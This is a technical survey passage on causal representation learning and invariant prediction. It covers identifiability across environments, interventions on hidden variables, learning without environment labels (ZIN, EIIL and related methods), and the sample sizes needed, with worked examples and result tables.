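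Kamath and colleagues study environments determined by a parameter through an analytic function, whose behaviour on any small interval fixes its behaviour everywhere. They show that if the inputs and the target can take only finitely many values, almost any two environments are enough for the full IRM objective to identify everything that is invariant across the whole family. This holds because there are only finitely many candidate ways to group the inputs into features, and each misleading grouping looks invariant only for exceptional pairs of environments.

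With real-valued inputs there are infinitely many mixtures, and two environments no longer suffice in general. The environments of the running example also depend analytically on s, yet each pair of values has its own misleading mixture, unless s₁ + s₂ = 0. Its weight on x₂ is

(s₁ + s₂)/(s₁² + s₂² + 2)

which is 3/7 for s = 1 and s = 2. For real-valued inputs, the guarantee of Kamath and colleagues instead requires a whole range of training environments. If the function is merely continuous, even that can fail. They construct a family with a parameter between 0 and 1 in which training on every environment below 1/4 does not reveal which predictors are invariant in the rest.

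## Recovering hidden variables and whole causal graphs

The methods in the previous section learn features that predict one target. Causal representation learning has the harder aim of recovering all the variables that produced the raw inputs, such as the position, shape and colour of the objects in a photograph, along with the causal relations among them. In the usual model, hidden variables Z follow a structural causal model, and a mixing function g turns them into the observed inputs, X = g(Z). The distribution of Z changes across environments, but g stays the same. The theory usually assumes that g is invertible, so that X contains all the information in Z.

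### Why one distribution is not enough

A single distribution of X cannot determine Z, even with unlimited data. Suppose Z consists of two independent hidden variables, each Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. Rotating the pair by any angle gives two new variables with the same joint distribution. Another model can use the new variables and produce the same X if its mixing function first undoes the rotation. If the mixing can be nonlinear, the angle can depend on the distance from the origin, which makes the new variables nonlinear functions of the old ones. Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, prove that such alternative models exist for every fixed distribution of the hidden variables.

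Causal links between hidden variables add another ambiguity. Suppose the hidden variables in the running example are x₁ and y, with y = x₁ + e, where e is the noise in y. A model whose hidden variables are x₁ and e, with no causal link between them, can produce the same data if its mixing function does the addition. von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023) point out in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* that noise terms can replace the causal variables in this way in any model with causally linked hidden variables.

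Some ambiguity is harmless. Nothing in X reveals the order in which to list the hidden variables or the units in which to measure them. The theorems therefore say that Z is identifiable "up to" certain changes:

- Up to reordering and rescaling: each learned variable is an invertible function of one true variable.
- Up to mixing within a block: a group of learned variables is an invertible function of a group of true ones. The learned group then contains all the information about the true group and nothing else, which is called block-identifiability.
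- Up to mixing with causes: each learned variable may also contain some of the true variable's parents or ancestors.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that if neither g nor the causal mechanisms have a known form, interventions can identify the hidden variables only up to reordering and rescaling. Without the original units, a model cannot predict the exact outcome of an intervention. It can still measure the strength of each causal link, using an information-theoretic quantity that does not depend on units.

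### Environments that change every hidden variable

A variational autoencoder is a neural network that compresses inputs into a few hidden variables and reconstructs the inputs from them. Khemakhem and colleagues' identifiable version also receives a label for each input, such as its environment. The hidden variables must be independent given the label, and each has a distribution with k parameters that depend on the label. For n hidden variables, the theorem requires nk + 1 environments whose parameters differ in linearly independent ways. For example, ten Gaussian variables with changing means and variances require 21 environments. With unlimited data from these environments, the model can identify the variables up to reordering and rescaling.

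Changing only the means of Gaussian variables is not enough to identify them. If both variances are always 1, the rotated variables are also independent with variance 1 and differ from the originals only in their means, so adding environments cannot rule them out. But if one variance rises to 4 in some environment, the variables rotated by 45 degrees have a covariance of 1.5 there, which violates the independence assumption.

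In a simulation with five hidden variables and 40 environments of 1,000 cases each, the learned variables had an average correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. Ordinary variational autoencoders failed on the same data. Khemakhem and colleagues said that the theorem also covers discrete inputs, but withdrew the claim after finding an error in the proof.

Assuming that the hidden variables are independent given the environment rules out causal links between them. *Recovering Latent Causal Factor for Generalization to Distributional Shifts* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2021) relaxes this assumption and adds a label Y to predict. Its latent causal invariance models have two groups of hidden variables, S for the object and Z for the context. Both produce the image X, but only S causes Y. A hidden common cause C makes S and Z correlated. In the paper's example, a photographer who goes out on sunny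 mornings mostly takes pictures of dogs on grass, and one who goes out on snowy evenings mostly takes pictures of cats on snow. The distributions of C, S and Z can change between environments, but P(Y | S) and P(X | S, Z) stay constant.

Sun and colleagues prove, under technical conditions that include an invertible mixing function, that the data are enough to separate S from Z and determine P(Y | S). If C takes R values, the theorem requires at least R environments whose vectors of frequencies for these values are linearly independent. The parameters of S and Z must also vary enough across the combinations of environment and value of C. Each value of C acts like an extra, unlabelled environment, so the number of labelled environments can be smaller than nk + 1. The model excludes features like x₂ in the running example, which responds to y directly, because it assumes that Z carries no further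 information about Y once S is known.

### Interventions on hidden variables

When the hidden variables cause one another, most results rely on perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its causes and give it a distribution of its own. *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Squires, Seigal and colleagues, 2022) proves that, when the causal relations and the mixing are both linear, one undisturbed environment and one perfect intervention on each hidden variable are sufficient, and in the worst case necessary, to recover the variables and their causal graph. The learner does not have to know which variable each intervention targets.

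The example with hidden x₁ and y shows why every variable needs an intervention. An environment that raises the variance of x₁ is equally consistent with the rival model, in which the hidden variables are x₁ and e. Suppose another environment cuts y off from x₁ and gives y a variance of 1. Then e = y − x₁ has a covariance of −0.5 with x₁. Under the rival model, an intervention on e would have to make e depend on x₁, which a perfect intervention cannot do. Changing only the variance of e would not have helped, because that change also fits the rival model. With soft interventions, which change a variable's dependence on its causes without removing that dependence, the linear theory in general recovers only which variables are upstream of which.

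To find the graph, Squires and colleagues subtract the inverse covariance matrix of the undisturbed environment from that of every other environment. The difference has rank 1 if the targeted variable has no causes and rank 2 otherwise. Linear mixing does not change the rank, so the variables with no causes can be identified from the observed data.

*Linear causal disentanglement via higher-order cumulants* (Leyes Carreno, Meroni and Seigal, 2024) extends the result for perfect interventions to cases with more hidden than observed variables. *Learning nonparametric latent causal graphs with unknown interventions* (Jiang and Aragam, 2023) recovers the hidden graph without assuming linearity or a known number of hidden variables. This method also needs at most one intervention per hidden variable, but it restricts the possible graphs.

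If both the mixing and the causal relations can have any smooth form, one perfect intervention on each variable is enough for two hidden variables, apart from finely tuned cases. For larger numbers, the theorem of von Kügelgen and colleagues uses two different perfect interventions on each variable, and the learner must know which environments form a pair. Within a pair, the mixing function and all causal mechanisms except that of the target v are the same. Dividing one density of X by the other cancels everything they share:

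p(x) / p′(x) = p(v) / p′(v)

If the ratio on the right always rises or always falls as v increases, each value of the ratio corresponds to exactly one value of v. For example, if the numerator and denominator are Gaussian densities of v with variance 1 and means 1 and 0, respectively, the logarithm of the ratio is v − 1/2.

Real interventions often affect several variables at once. Lee, Jin and Aragam (2026) argue in *Beyond identifiability* that this can be an advantage. In their linear model, an intervention holds its targets constant, and the learner does not know which variables are targeted. For every pair of hidden variables, one environment must intervene on the first but not the second, and another on the second but not the first. The number of environments then needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of hidden variables. For example, nine well-chosen interventions can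 cover 100 hidden variables, while single-variable interventions would require 100. The theorem also requires data at two noise levels, with each variable's noise variance changing by a different factor.

*Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (Ng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) allows nonlinear mixing and soft interventions on several unknown targets. One of its theorems assumes that each hidden variable is a function of its parents plus Gaussian noise. The second derivative of the log density with respect to a variable is then constant if the variable has no children, and generally varies otherwise if the relations are nonlinear. The method can therefore find the variables at the bottom of the graph first and work upwards.

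The theorem shows that the whole graph can be recovered, but each variable may remain mixed with any of its parents that are also parents of all its children. If the entire graph is x₁ → y, then y remains mixed with x₁, because y has no children. The environments must also vary in many respects, at least eight even when there are only two hidden variables and one causes the other.

### Pairs that share some hidden variables

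Paired data can isolate a block of hidden variables without interventions on them. A common way to train image models without labels is to crop or recolour each picture in two ways and teach the network to give both versions similar representations. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) models the two versions as g(c, s) and g(c, s′), where the content c is the same in both and the style s may change. The style may depend on the content, and the variables within each block may depend on one another.

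The training objective for the representation Φ is to minimise

E[‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖²] − entropy of Φ(x)

The first term is zero only if the representation is the same for both versions. If every style variable has some chance of changing, such a representation can depend only on c. The entropy term prevents the network from discarding content, which it could otherwise do by giving every picture the same representation. With smooth, invertible mixing and the right number of outputs, the minimiser block-identifies the content but does not separate the individual content variables.

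A representation of the content can still contain information about style. In a simulation where style depended on content, the learned representation explained 99% of the variance in content and 80% of the variance in style. The figures were 98% and 37% when variables depended on one another within content and within style but not between the two, and 100% and 6% when all the variables were independent.

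The shared block consists of whatever the pairing leaves unchanged, whether or not it has a stable relation to a target. In an experiment with rendered objects of seven classes, von Kügelgen and colleagues altered the images only by small crops. The representation predicted the background hue perfectly but the object class with only 14% accuracy, which is chance level. When they also distorted the colours, class accuracy was 100%. Cropping therefore had not destroyed the class information, and the theory implies that the representation should have kept it in both cases. The network probably matched the cropped pairs by hue alone.

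Paired data are stronger than data from separate environments because each pair shows the same case in two different styles, whereas two hospitals, for example, usually provide records of different patients.

### What the results have in common

*Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (Yao, Rancati and colleagues, 2024) derives 30 existing results from one theorem. The theorem applies when the learner knows that some property of a block of hidden variables is the same across certain datasets. For pairs, this property is the block's exact value. For an intervention on a single variable, it can be the distribution of the variables not downstream of the target. A representation block-identifies the block if it has the same invariance and retains all the information about the block.

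The main condition is that any function that also depends on variables outside the block must not have the property. In the running example, x₁ has the same distribution at s = 1 and s = 2. The condition fails because the mixture 3x₁ − x₂ has variance 3.5 in both environments, so its distribution does not change either. Adding a third environment with s = 3 rules out this mixture, because its variance there is 5.5. Other papers call similar requirements "sufficient variability" or "interventional discrepancy".

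Yao and colleagues also prove that variables outside all the invariant blocks generally cannot be identified. Such variables may be identifiable if they are independent of the invariant ones and the representation keeps all the information in X. Yao and colleagues' framework does not directly cover proofs like those of Khemakhem and colleagues, in which every hidden variable changes.

The invariance can arise without a real intervention. In a simulation with z₁ → z₂ → z₃, Yao and colleagues replaced z₂ with an unrelated variable but let z₃ still depend on the original z₂, which no causal intervention could do. The learned block explained 86% of the variance in z₁, 87% in z₃ and 7% in z₂. Finding these variables therefore doesn't require causal assumptions, but Yao and colleagues note that finding the graph often does.

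### The causal graph of observed variables

When the variables are observed, the remaining task is to find the arrows between them. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, prove that a base environment and two auxiliary ones are enough to identify these arrows, whatever the number of variables and the form of the causal relations. The result holds if the graph has no loops or hidden common causes, the function from the noise terms to the variables is smoothly invertible, and all causal equations stay the same across environments while only the distributions of the noise terms change.

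The argument uses the slope of the log density with respect to each variable. Subtracting an auxiliary environment's slope from the base environment's cancels the terms that come only from the shape of the equations. For a variable without children, this leaves a function of its own noise multiplied by a factor that is the same for both auxiliary environments. Dividing one auxiliary environment's difference by the other's cancels this factor. The ratio then depends only on the variable's own noise, so it is independent of all other variables.

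In one example, y = x₁ + e, where x₁ and e each have mean 0 and variance 0.5 in the base environment. The first auxiliary environment raises the variance of x₁ to 2 and that of e to 1. The second instead raises the mean of x₁ to 2 and that of e to 1.

| Variable | Slope difference, first environment | Slope difference, second environment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −1.5x₁ + e | −2 | 0.75x₁ − 0.5e |
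| y | −e | −2 | 0.5e |

The ratio for y is independent of x₁, while the ratio for x₁ is correlated with y, so the arrow runs from x₁ to y. In larger graphs, the method removes the childless variable and repeats the test. If the first auxiliary environment had raised both variances to 1, the ratio for x₁ would have been 0.5x₁ − 0.5e, which is independent of y in the base environment, so the test could not have determined the direction. The theorem excludes such coincidences by assuming a form of faithfulness.

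The theorem requires every noise term to shift, including the target's, whereas invariant causal prediction requires the target's noise to keep its distribution. The original running example does not satisfy the theorem's assumptions, because its environments change the coefficient s in the equation for x₂. Montagna and Locatello show that the absence of a shift in some noise terms can be detected from the data, but how much of the graph is identifiable in that case is still an open question.

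Under slightly stronger conditions, the three environments also identify the causal equations, up to the units of the noise terms. Researchers can then use the model to answer counterfactual questions, such as what would have happened to a particular case under another treatment. The theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues requires more environments as the number of variables grows because it does not assume that the mixing function comes from a graph without loops.

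Montagna and Locatello used simulated graphs, with 3,000 observations per environment, to test an algorithm based on the proof. Its average error was about 0.1 for three variables and 0.3 for 20, where 0 is a correct causal order and 1 is the worst. Methods designed for a single environment did no better than a random order.

### Causal models in agents that adapt

A causal model makes it possible to choose good decisions after a known intervention. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove a converse: an agent that makes good decisions under enough distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model. They measure performance by regret, the expected utility that the agent loses compared with the best possible decision. The theorem makes three main assumptions:

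- The agent has low regret under every local intervention, which changes a variable's value by a fixed rule that ignores the other variables, and under every random mixture of such interventions.
- The best decision depends on the distribution of the environment.
- The decision does not affect the utility through other variables. Classification satisfies this, but steering a robot does not.

For almost all such tasks, the optimal decisions determine the causal graph and the probabilities of all variables that influence the utility. The proof finds the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose X causes Y, both are 0 or 1, and the agent earns 1 for guessing Y correctly without seeing X. A shift sets X to 1 with probability q and otherwise sets Y to 0. If p is the probability of Y = 1 given X = 1, then Y equals 1 with probability q·p, and the optimal guess changes from 0 to 1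 when q·p passes 1/2. If the agent switches at q = 0.625, then p must be 0.8. A similar test with X set to 0 shows whether X affects Y.

An agent with a regret of up to 0.05 could switch slightly too early or too late, so its switch at 0.625 only shows that p is between 0.76 and 0.84. In general, the error in the recovered probabilities grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small, and weak causal links may be missing from the recovered graph. "Learned" here means that an observer could reconstruct the model from the agent's decisions. The theorem does not establish how the agent stores this information.

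Richens and Everitt expected the result to extend to agents whose actions change their environment. Later work cited in *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) covers that case. Richens, Everitt and two co-authors followed with *General agents contain world models* (2025), which is about agents that can pursue many goals.

The theorem also implies that if the training data do not determine the causal relations, no learning algorithm can guarantee low regret under all these shifts. For example, if the data come from s = 1 alone, the earlier rival model in which x₂ causes y fits them perfectly. If an intervention then sets x₂ at random, the best predictor of y is x₁ under the true model but (2/3)·x₁ + (1/3)·x₂ under the rival.

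The worst-case guarantee for the predictor x₁ requires less knowledge because it doesn't depend on a model of how x₂ arises. But x₁ has a regret of 0.33 at s = −2, and removing that regret would require knowing how x₂ responds to y.

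## When nobody has labelled the environments

Every method described so far requires a record of which environment each case came from. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, point out that modern datasets often merge several sources without recording which source each case came from. The merged data are still heterogeneous, so several methods are designed to recover the environments from the data.

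Identifying invariant features depends on comparing environments, and mixing their data removes that comparison. In the running example, regressing y on x₂ alone gives a coefficient of 1/2 in one environment and 2/5 in the other, but the mixed data give only one coefficient, 3/7.

### The impossibility theorem

*ZIN* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) proves that inputs and labels alone cannot identify the invariant features without further assumptions. The counterexample compares two processes, each with a label Y that is 0 or 1 with equal probability, two binary features, and two equally common environments. In process A, X₁ is invariant and equals Y 75% of the time, while X₂ equals Y 80% of the time in one environment and 90% in the other. In process B, X₂ is invariant and equals Y 85% of the time, while X₁ equals Y 80% of the time in one environment and 70% in the other. The table shows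 how often each combination occurs.

| Data | Both equal Y | Only X₁ equals Y | Only X₂ equals Y | Neither equals Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process A, environment 1 | 0.600 | 0.150 | 0.200 | 0.050 |
| Process A, environment 2 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.225 | 0.025 |
| Process B, environment 1 | 0.680 | 0.120 | 0.170 | 0.030 |
| Process B, environment 2 | 0.595 | 0.105 | 0.255 | 0.045 |
| Either process, mixed | 0.6375 | 0.1125 | 0.2125 | 0.0375 |

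The two processes have the same mixture. An algorithm that receives only the mixture must return the same predictor for both, so it fails on at least one of them.

The general proof constructs a second process in which the features swap roles. This process draws the environment-specific features from their mixed distribution, then Y given those features, and finally the invariant features given both. It has the same mixed distribution as the original process, but the environment-specific features now cause Y. In the running example, x₂ causes y in the second process.

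Assumptions about the form of the data can remove the ambiguity. If we know that each environment in the running example is Gaussian, the mixed data determine both environments, because a finite mixture of Gaussians decomposes into Gaussians in only one way. Lin and colleagues argue that methods that succeed without environment labels depend on some assumption, which their designers should state.

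Process A describes Colored MNIST, with X₁ as the digit's shape and X₂ as its colour. Lin and colleagues used process B to build a counterpart, MCOLOR, in which colour is invariant and shape is misleading. In the test environment, the misleading feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time. EIIL, a method explained below that doesn't need environment labels, did well on one dataset and badly on the other.

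| Method | Uses environment labels | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| Training on the invariant feature only | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

### Side information in place of labels

Many datasets record something else about each case, such as its time or place. ZIN uses this side information Z to form groups that serve as environments. Let ρ(Z) be a grouping of the cases that depends only on Z, and let H(Y | ·) be the lowest expected loss with which the listed variables can predict Y. For cross-entropy loss, this is the conditional entropy. Lin and colleagues require two conditions:

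- Preservation: H(Y | X_inv, ρ(Z)) = H(Y | X_inv) for every grouping ρ. Given the invariant features, the groups reveal nothing more about Y.
- Exposure: for every environment-specific feature X_k, some grouping ρ makes H(Y | X_k) − H(Y | X_k, ρ(Z)) at least C, where C is a positive constant. Its relation to Y therefore differs between the groups.

The training procedure learns the groups and the predictor together:

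1. Choose a number of groups K. Set up a small network ρ that takes only Z and returns the probability that a case belongs to each group.
2. Train features Φ and one shared predictor on all the data.
3. For each group, fit a separate predictor on the same features. The penalty is the total amount by which the separate predictors reduce the error.
4. Adjust ρ to make the penalty as large as possible.
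5. Adjust Φ and the shared predictor to minimise the pooled error plus λ times the penalty, and repeat.

Suppose s changed from 1 to 2 partway through the running example, and Z is the date of each observation. Both conditions hold, and the most damaging grouping splits the data at the date of the change. The errors with linear predictors are as follows.

| Inputs used | Error of the shared predictor | Average error of separate predictors | Penalty | λ above which x₁ wins |
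|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | – |
| x₂ | 0.357 | 0.350 | 0.007 | 20 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.263 | 0.250 | 0.013 | 18 |

Lin and colleagues prove that the procedure selects exactly the invariant features if both conditions hold and λ is in a suitable range. The theorem also assumes that the predictor is flexible enough, that every feature adds information about Y, and that adding a feature never cancels the penalty of an environment-specific one. With a perfectly flexible predictor, the theorem's lower limit for λ is proportional to H(Y)/C, so weak exposure requires a heavy penalty, as weak heterogeneity does in EILLS. The two conditions are also necessary, because if either fails, some other set of features scores better than the invariant set. The theory extends to linearly scrambled inputs under the general position condition of Arjovsky and colleagues, but not to nonlinear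 learned features.

The experiments use a simpler version in which the penalty is the squared gradient of each group's error, rather than the gain from a separate predictor. ρ is trained against a pooled model, and the groups are then frozen for the final training. If the pooled model used only invariant features, no grouping by Z could raise the penalty, so training ρ would not produce useful groups.

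Lin and colleagues tested the conditions on simulated data in which the misleading relation changes along one of two map coordinates. "Worst" is the lowest accuracy among four test environments.

| Information used to form the groups | Condition violated | Average accuracy | Worst accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coordinates | None | 78.8% | 77.3% |
| The coordinate that matters | None | 78.8% | 77.2% |
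| The other coordinate | Exposure | 56.3% | 16.8% |
| The inputs X | Preservation | 59.9% | 26.0% |
| The inputs and the label | Preservation | 71.1% | 58.9% |

Grouping the data by the label fails because each group directly reveals Y, which makes even the invariant relation look unstable. Grouping by the inputs also fails, because the inputs include effects of Y.

For real data, Lin and colleagues recommend using as much side information as possible, as long as it is related to Y only through the invariant features. This rules out direct causes and effects of Y. In a land-cover task with test locations in Africa, grouping by latitude and longitude gave 66.1% accuracy, and grouping by climate gave 62.5%. They attribute the difference to climate itself helping to predict land cover.

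In another test, the task was to recognise smiling in celebrity portraits, with gender as the misleading feature. With one annotated attribute as side information, the worst accuracy was 47.6%, the same as with pooled training. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. The seven attributes include high cheekbones, which smiling plausibly affects, so this choice may not meet the preservation condition.

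### Splitting the data by a first model's errors

Without side information, a common approach is to train an ordinary model and study where it goes wrong. Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), by Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, has three steps:

1. Train a model on the pooled data and freeze it.
2. Divide the cases into two groups so that the relation between the model's output and the label differs as much as possible between them.
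3. Treat the groups as environments and train a new model with an invariant method such as IRM.

If the first model uses only the misleading feature, an optimal split puts the cases where that feature agrees with the label in one group and the rest in the other. On Colored MNIST, colour would then agree with the label 100% of the time in one group and 0% in the other, a much larger difference than between the 80% and 90% in the original environments. EIIL reached 68.4% test accuracy, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments.

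EIIL also helped on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, while a method given the combination labels reached 84.6%. A partly trained first model worked better here, and Creager and colleagues suspect this is because networks learn easy features such as background colour early in training.

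However, the splitting objective has other optima. Creager and colleagues note that splitting the cases by label, with one label in each group, also violates invariance as much as possible. No informative feature is invariant across such groups. Lin and colleagues attribute the problem to EIIL being free to assign each case to either group, which lets the split depend on the label and so violates preservation.

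Heterogeneous risk minimisation, by Liu and colleagues, learns the environments and the invariant relation jointly. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (2021) extends the method from given inputs to learned features. One module clusters the data into environments, and another uses those environments to find an invariant direction. The first module then clusters the data again using differences at right angles to that direction, and the two steps repeat. According to Lin and colleagues, this approach assumes that the misleading features differ more between clusters than the causal ones do.

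The FEED method is designed to make the first model rely more on the misleading feature. It randomly splits the cases into two groups and trains a classifier on the first, with a loss that gives more weight to cases the classifier already predicts confidently. After each pass, a case is assigned to the first group if the classifier predicts it better than a copy of itself with reversed outputs does, and to the second group otherwise. The first group gradually fills with cases that follow the easily learned rule.

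*Discovering environments with XRM* (2023) trains two classifiers on separate random halves of the data. When one confidently mislabels an example from the other's half, the other learns to copy the mistake, which makes it rely more on misleading correlations. The method then assigns each example to an environment according to whether the classifier trained on the other half mislabels it.

### When the first model learns the invariant feature

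Methods that split the data by a first model's errors assume that this model relies on the environment-specific feature. In the mixture from the impossibility example, X₂ is the more accurate feature, so suppose the first model uses it. One group then contains the 85% of cases in which X₂ equals Y, and the other contains the remaining 15%. X₁ equals Y in 75% of the cases in both groups (0.6375/0.85 and 0.1125/0.15), so the invariant method keeps X₁ and drops X₂. This is correct for process A, but for process B, where the assumption fails, it discards the invariant feature, which explains EIIL's 17.8% on MCOLOR. X₂ would have looked invariant instead, with 85% agreement in both groups, if the first model had used X₁.

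Creager and colleagues observed the same failure when they varied the label noise in Colored MNIST. Above 20% noise, the first model learned colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM with environment labels. Below 10%, shape predicted the label better than colour, so the first model learned shape and EIIL failed. Replacing the first model with a hand-coded colour classifier gave good results at every noise level.

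Simulations by Lin and colleagues show a similar pattern when the misleading relation changes over time. The first two columns give the probability that each feature indicates the correct label in training, ignoring noise in the feature's value. ZIN uses time as side information.

| Invariant feature | Misleading feature, average | Worst accuracy, pooled | Worst accuracy, EIIL | Worst accuracy, ZIN |
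|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.85 | 57.3% | 16.8% | 85.4% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 42.0% | 46.7% | 82.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 23.4% | 53.8% | 75.9% |
| 0.80 | 0.85 | 25.8% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 15.1% | 56.4% | 72.8% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 7.6% | 59.4% | 64.7% |

EIIL did worse than pooled training only in the first row, where the invariant feature is the better predictor. Heterogeneous risk minimisation stayed at about 50%, or chance level, in all six settings.

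FEED relies on how quickly a network learns a feature rather than how well the feature predicts, so it still found the split by colour on a version of Colored MNIST with only 10% label noise, where shape predicts better than colour. But in MCOLOR the easily learned feature is the invariant one, so splitting by that feature would remove it.

Generating new environments carries a similar risk. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) studies methods that split each graph into supposedly invariant and misleading parts, then recombine parts from different graphs. In its example, the invariant part fails to match the label 25% of the time and the misleading part 15% on average. If the model confuses the two, the truly invariant part fails to match the label 50% of the time in the generated data, which makes it useless for prediction, while the misleading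 part's rate stays at 15%.

### Checking a constructed split

Recent work mostly keeps the learned split and changes the training that follows. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) builds on ZIN, which it describes as assuming that every training environment is a mixture of a fixed number of linearly independent basic environments. *Environment-Conditioned Tail Reweighting for Invariant Learning under Mixed Shifts* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) adds larger weights for difficult cases within each environment.

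They also test whether the side information matters by shuffling it between cases. In a house-price task, where the side information was the year of construction, shuffling raised the squared error from 0.41 to 0.51 for their method, and from 0.48 to 0.70 for a simpler total-variation method without the extra weights. Results varied considerably over the five runs. If we treat the runs as independent, the increase is about one standard error for their method and 2.5 for the simpler one.

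On Adult, a census dataset for predicting income, shuffling left accuracy at about 84%. Even the observed groups, defined by race and sex, did no better than a random permutation of them, so any improvement over other methods on this task cannot come from the groups. The test requires labelled data from new environments because a useful split often raises the error on the training data.

*Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a check that needs only training data. It requires at least one input to carry 0.05 nats of information about the environment (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The paper's four splits score between 0.40 and 0.63. One split comes from clustering a first classifier's residuals. Another comes from clustering the inputs themselves, so a high score for that split is almost automatic.

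The check can reject a useful split and accept a harmful one. In process A, each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability in both environments, so neither input carries information about the environment. Yet the environment labels are enough for IRM to identify X₁. Splitting the running example by the value of x₂ would easily pass the check but would disturb the relation between x₁ and y.

The number of groups can also affect whether a method finds the invariant feature. *Continuous Invariance Learning* (2023) considers the extreme in which each environment contains one observation, as when an analyst cuts a time series at every observation. It proves that, under certain conditions, a method that penalises the variance of errors between environments then has a probability of at least 1/4 of failing to identify the invariant feature. ZIN learns to combine neighbouring times or places. In simulations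 by Lin and colleagues, its accuracy changed little when K varied from 2 to 16.

The groups in a constructed split must also vary in the way recorded environments would need to. For a Gaussian model in which environments differ only in the label-dependent mean of the misleading features, *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that the invariant features are identifiable if, for every direction in the misleading features, the mean differs between some pair of environments. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, since fewer environments can be enough when the misleading features vary in a more restricted way. If the mean never changes, the invariant features cannot be recovered. An analyst can measure whether relations change between groups, but cannot directly test whether the split preserves the invariant relation without knowing the invariant features.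 The analyst has to argue for that from knowledge of how the side information relates to the target.

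## How much data and computing recovery takes

The condition at the end of the previous section assumes unlimited data, so it leaves open how many observations are enough and whether an algorithm can find the invariant features in a reasonable time. If two environments are identical, no amount of data identifies these features. With s = 1 and s = 1.1 in the running example, the features can be identified, but detecting the difference between the environments takes a large sample. In some problems, even an analyst who knows every distribution exactly, and knows that at most one answer exists, has no fast way to find it.

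### Measuring the differences between environments

*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* takes up all three questions. Its sample-size results assume a linear Gaussian model with d inputs. The invariant features span k dimensions, have the same distribution in every environment, and determine Y up to noise. The other d − k dimensions respond to Y:

x_sp = μ_e·Y + noise of variance 1

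The vector μ_e changes between environments. After a change of units, the running example has this form with d = 2 and k = 1. In general, the learner is given a rotated version of the features, so it has to find a k-dimensional subspace.

The separation parameter γ (unrelated to the penalty weight γ in EILLS) measures how far apart the environments are:

1. For each environment-specific feature, compute its mean given the invariant features, and find the largest difference in this mean between any two environments.
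2. Take the largest of these differences over all the features.
3. Average its square over the distribution of the invariant features, and take the square root.

In the running example, the mean of x₂ given x₁ is s·x₁. This mean changes by x₁ between s = 1 and s = 2. Since x₁ has variance 0.5, γ is √0.5, or about 0.71. For s = 1 and s = 1.1, γ is about 0.07.

γ measures only the largest shift in any single feature, so it can be large even when some combination of features does not shift. In the earlier example with μ_e = (1, 2) and μ_e = (2, 1), each feature's coefficient changes by 1, but the two coefficients sum to 3 in both environments. Multiplying all the coefficients by 10 multiplies γ by 10, but the sum still looks invariant.

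A matrix of differences reveals such directions:

F = sum over pairs of environments of (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ

For a direction p of length 1, pᵀFp is the total squared change in p·μ_e. The smallest eigenvalue of F is this total for the direction along which μ_e changes least. In the example, the eigenvalues are 2 and 0, and the eigenvalue 0 corresponds to the direction (1, 1). Adding a third environment with μ_e = (0.5, −1) raises the eigenvalues to 15.1 and 2.4.

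F has full rank, d − k, when every direction shifts between some pair of environments. This is the identification condition from the previous section, and it is sufficient, apart from exceptional parameter values, for the following reason. The variance of Y is the same in every environment, so if the distribution of Y given some features is also the same, then so is the covariance between Y and its best prediction. Giving the environment-specific features the weights p adds a term proportional to p·μ_e to this covariance. When F has full rank, this term varies across environments for every non-zero p.

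Each environment after the first raises the rank of F by at most one, so full rank requires at least d − k + 1 environments. With 20 inputs and four invariant dimensions, the minimum is 17. In the running example, the minimum is two, although IRM needed a third environment to rule out a misleading mixture of x₁ and x₂. The criterion here compares whole conditional distributions, so it rejects the mixture because its error differs between the first two environments.

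### The critical sample size

Under further conditions, the paper derives a critical number of observations per environment:

n* = C·k(d − k) / (|E|·γ²)

|E| is the number of environments, and C is a constant that depends on the noise and on how strongly the inputs are correlated. If n is below n*/2, every estimator has a worst-case error above a fixed constant. If n is above 2n*, some estimator has an average squared error of at most a constant times k(d − k)/(n·|E|·γ²).

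The factor k(d − k) is the number of free parameters needed to specify a k-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. The factor γ² appears because two candidate subspaces a small distance θ apart produce distributions whose divergence is proportional to γ²θ², so each observation is less informative when separation is weak.

With six inputs, two invariant dimensions and five environments (the minimum for full rank), the formula gives n* = 10·C samples per environment when γ = 0.4 and 40·C when γ = 0.2. Halving the diversity therefore quadruples the data requirement, raising the total over all environments from 50·C to 200·C. The formula depends on n and |E| only through their product, so spreading the same total over more environments helps only if the new environments also increase γ.

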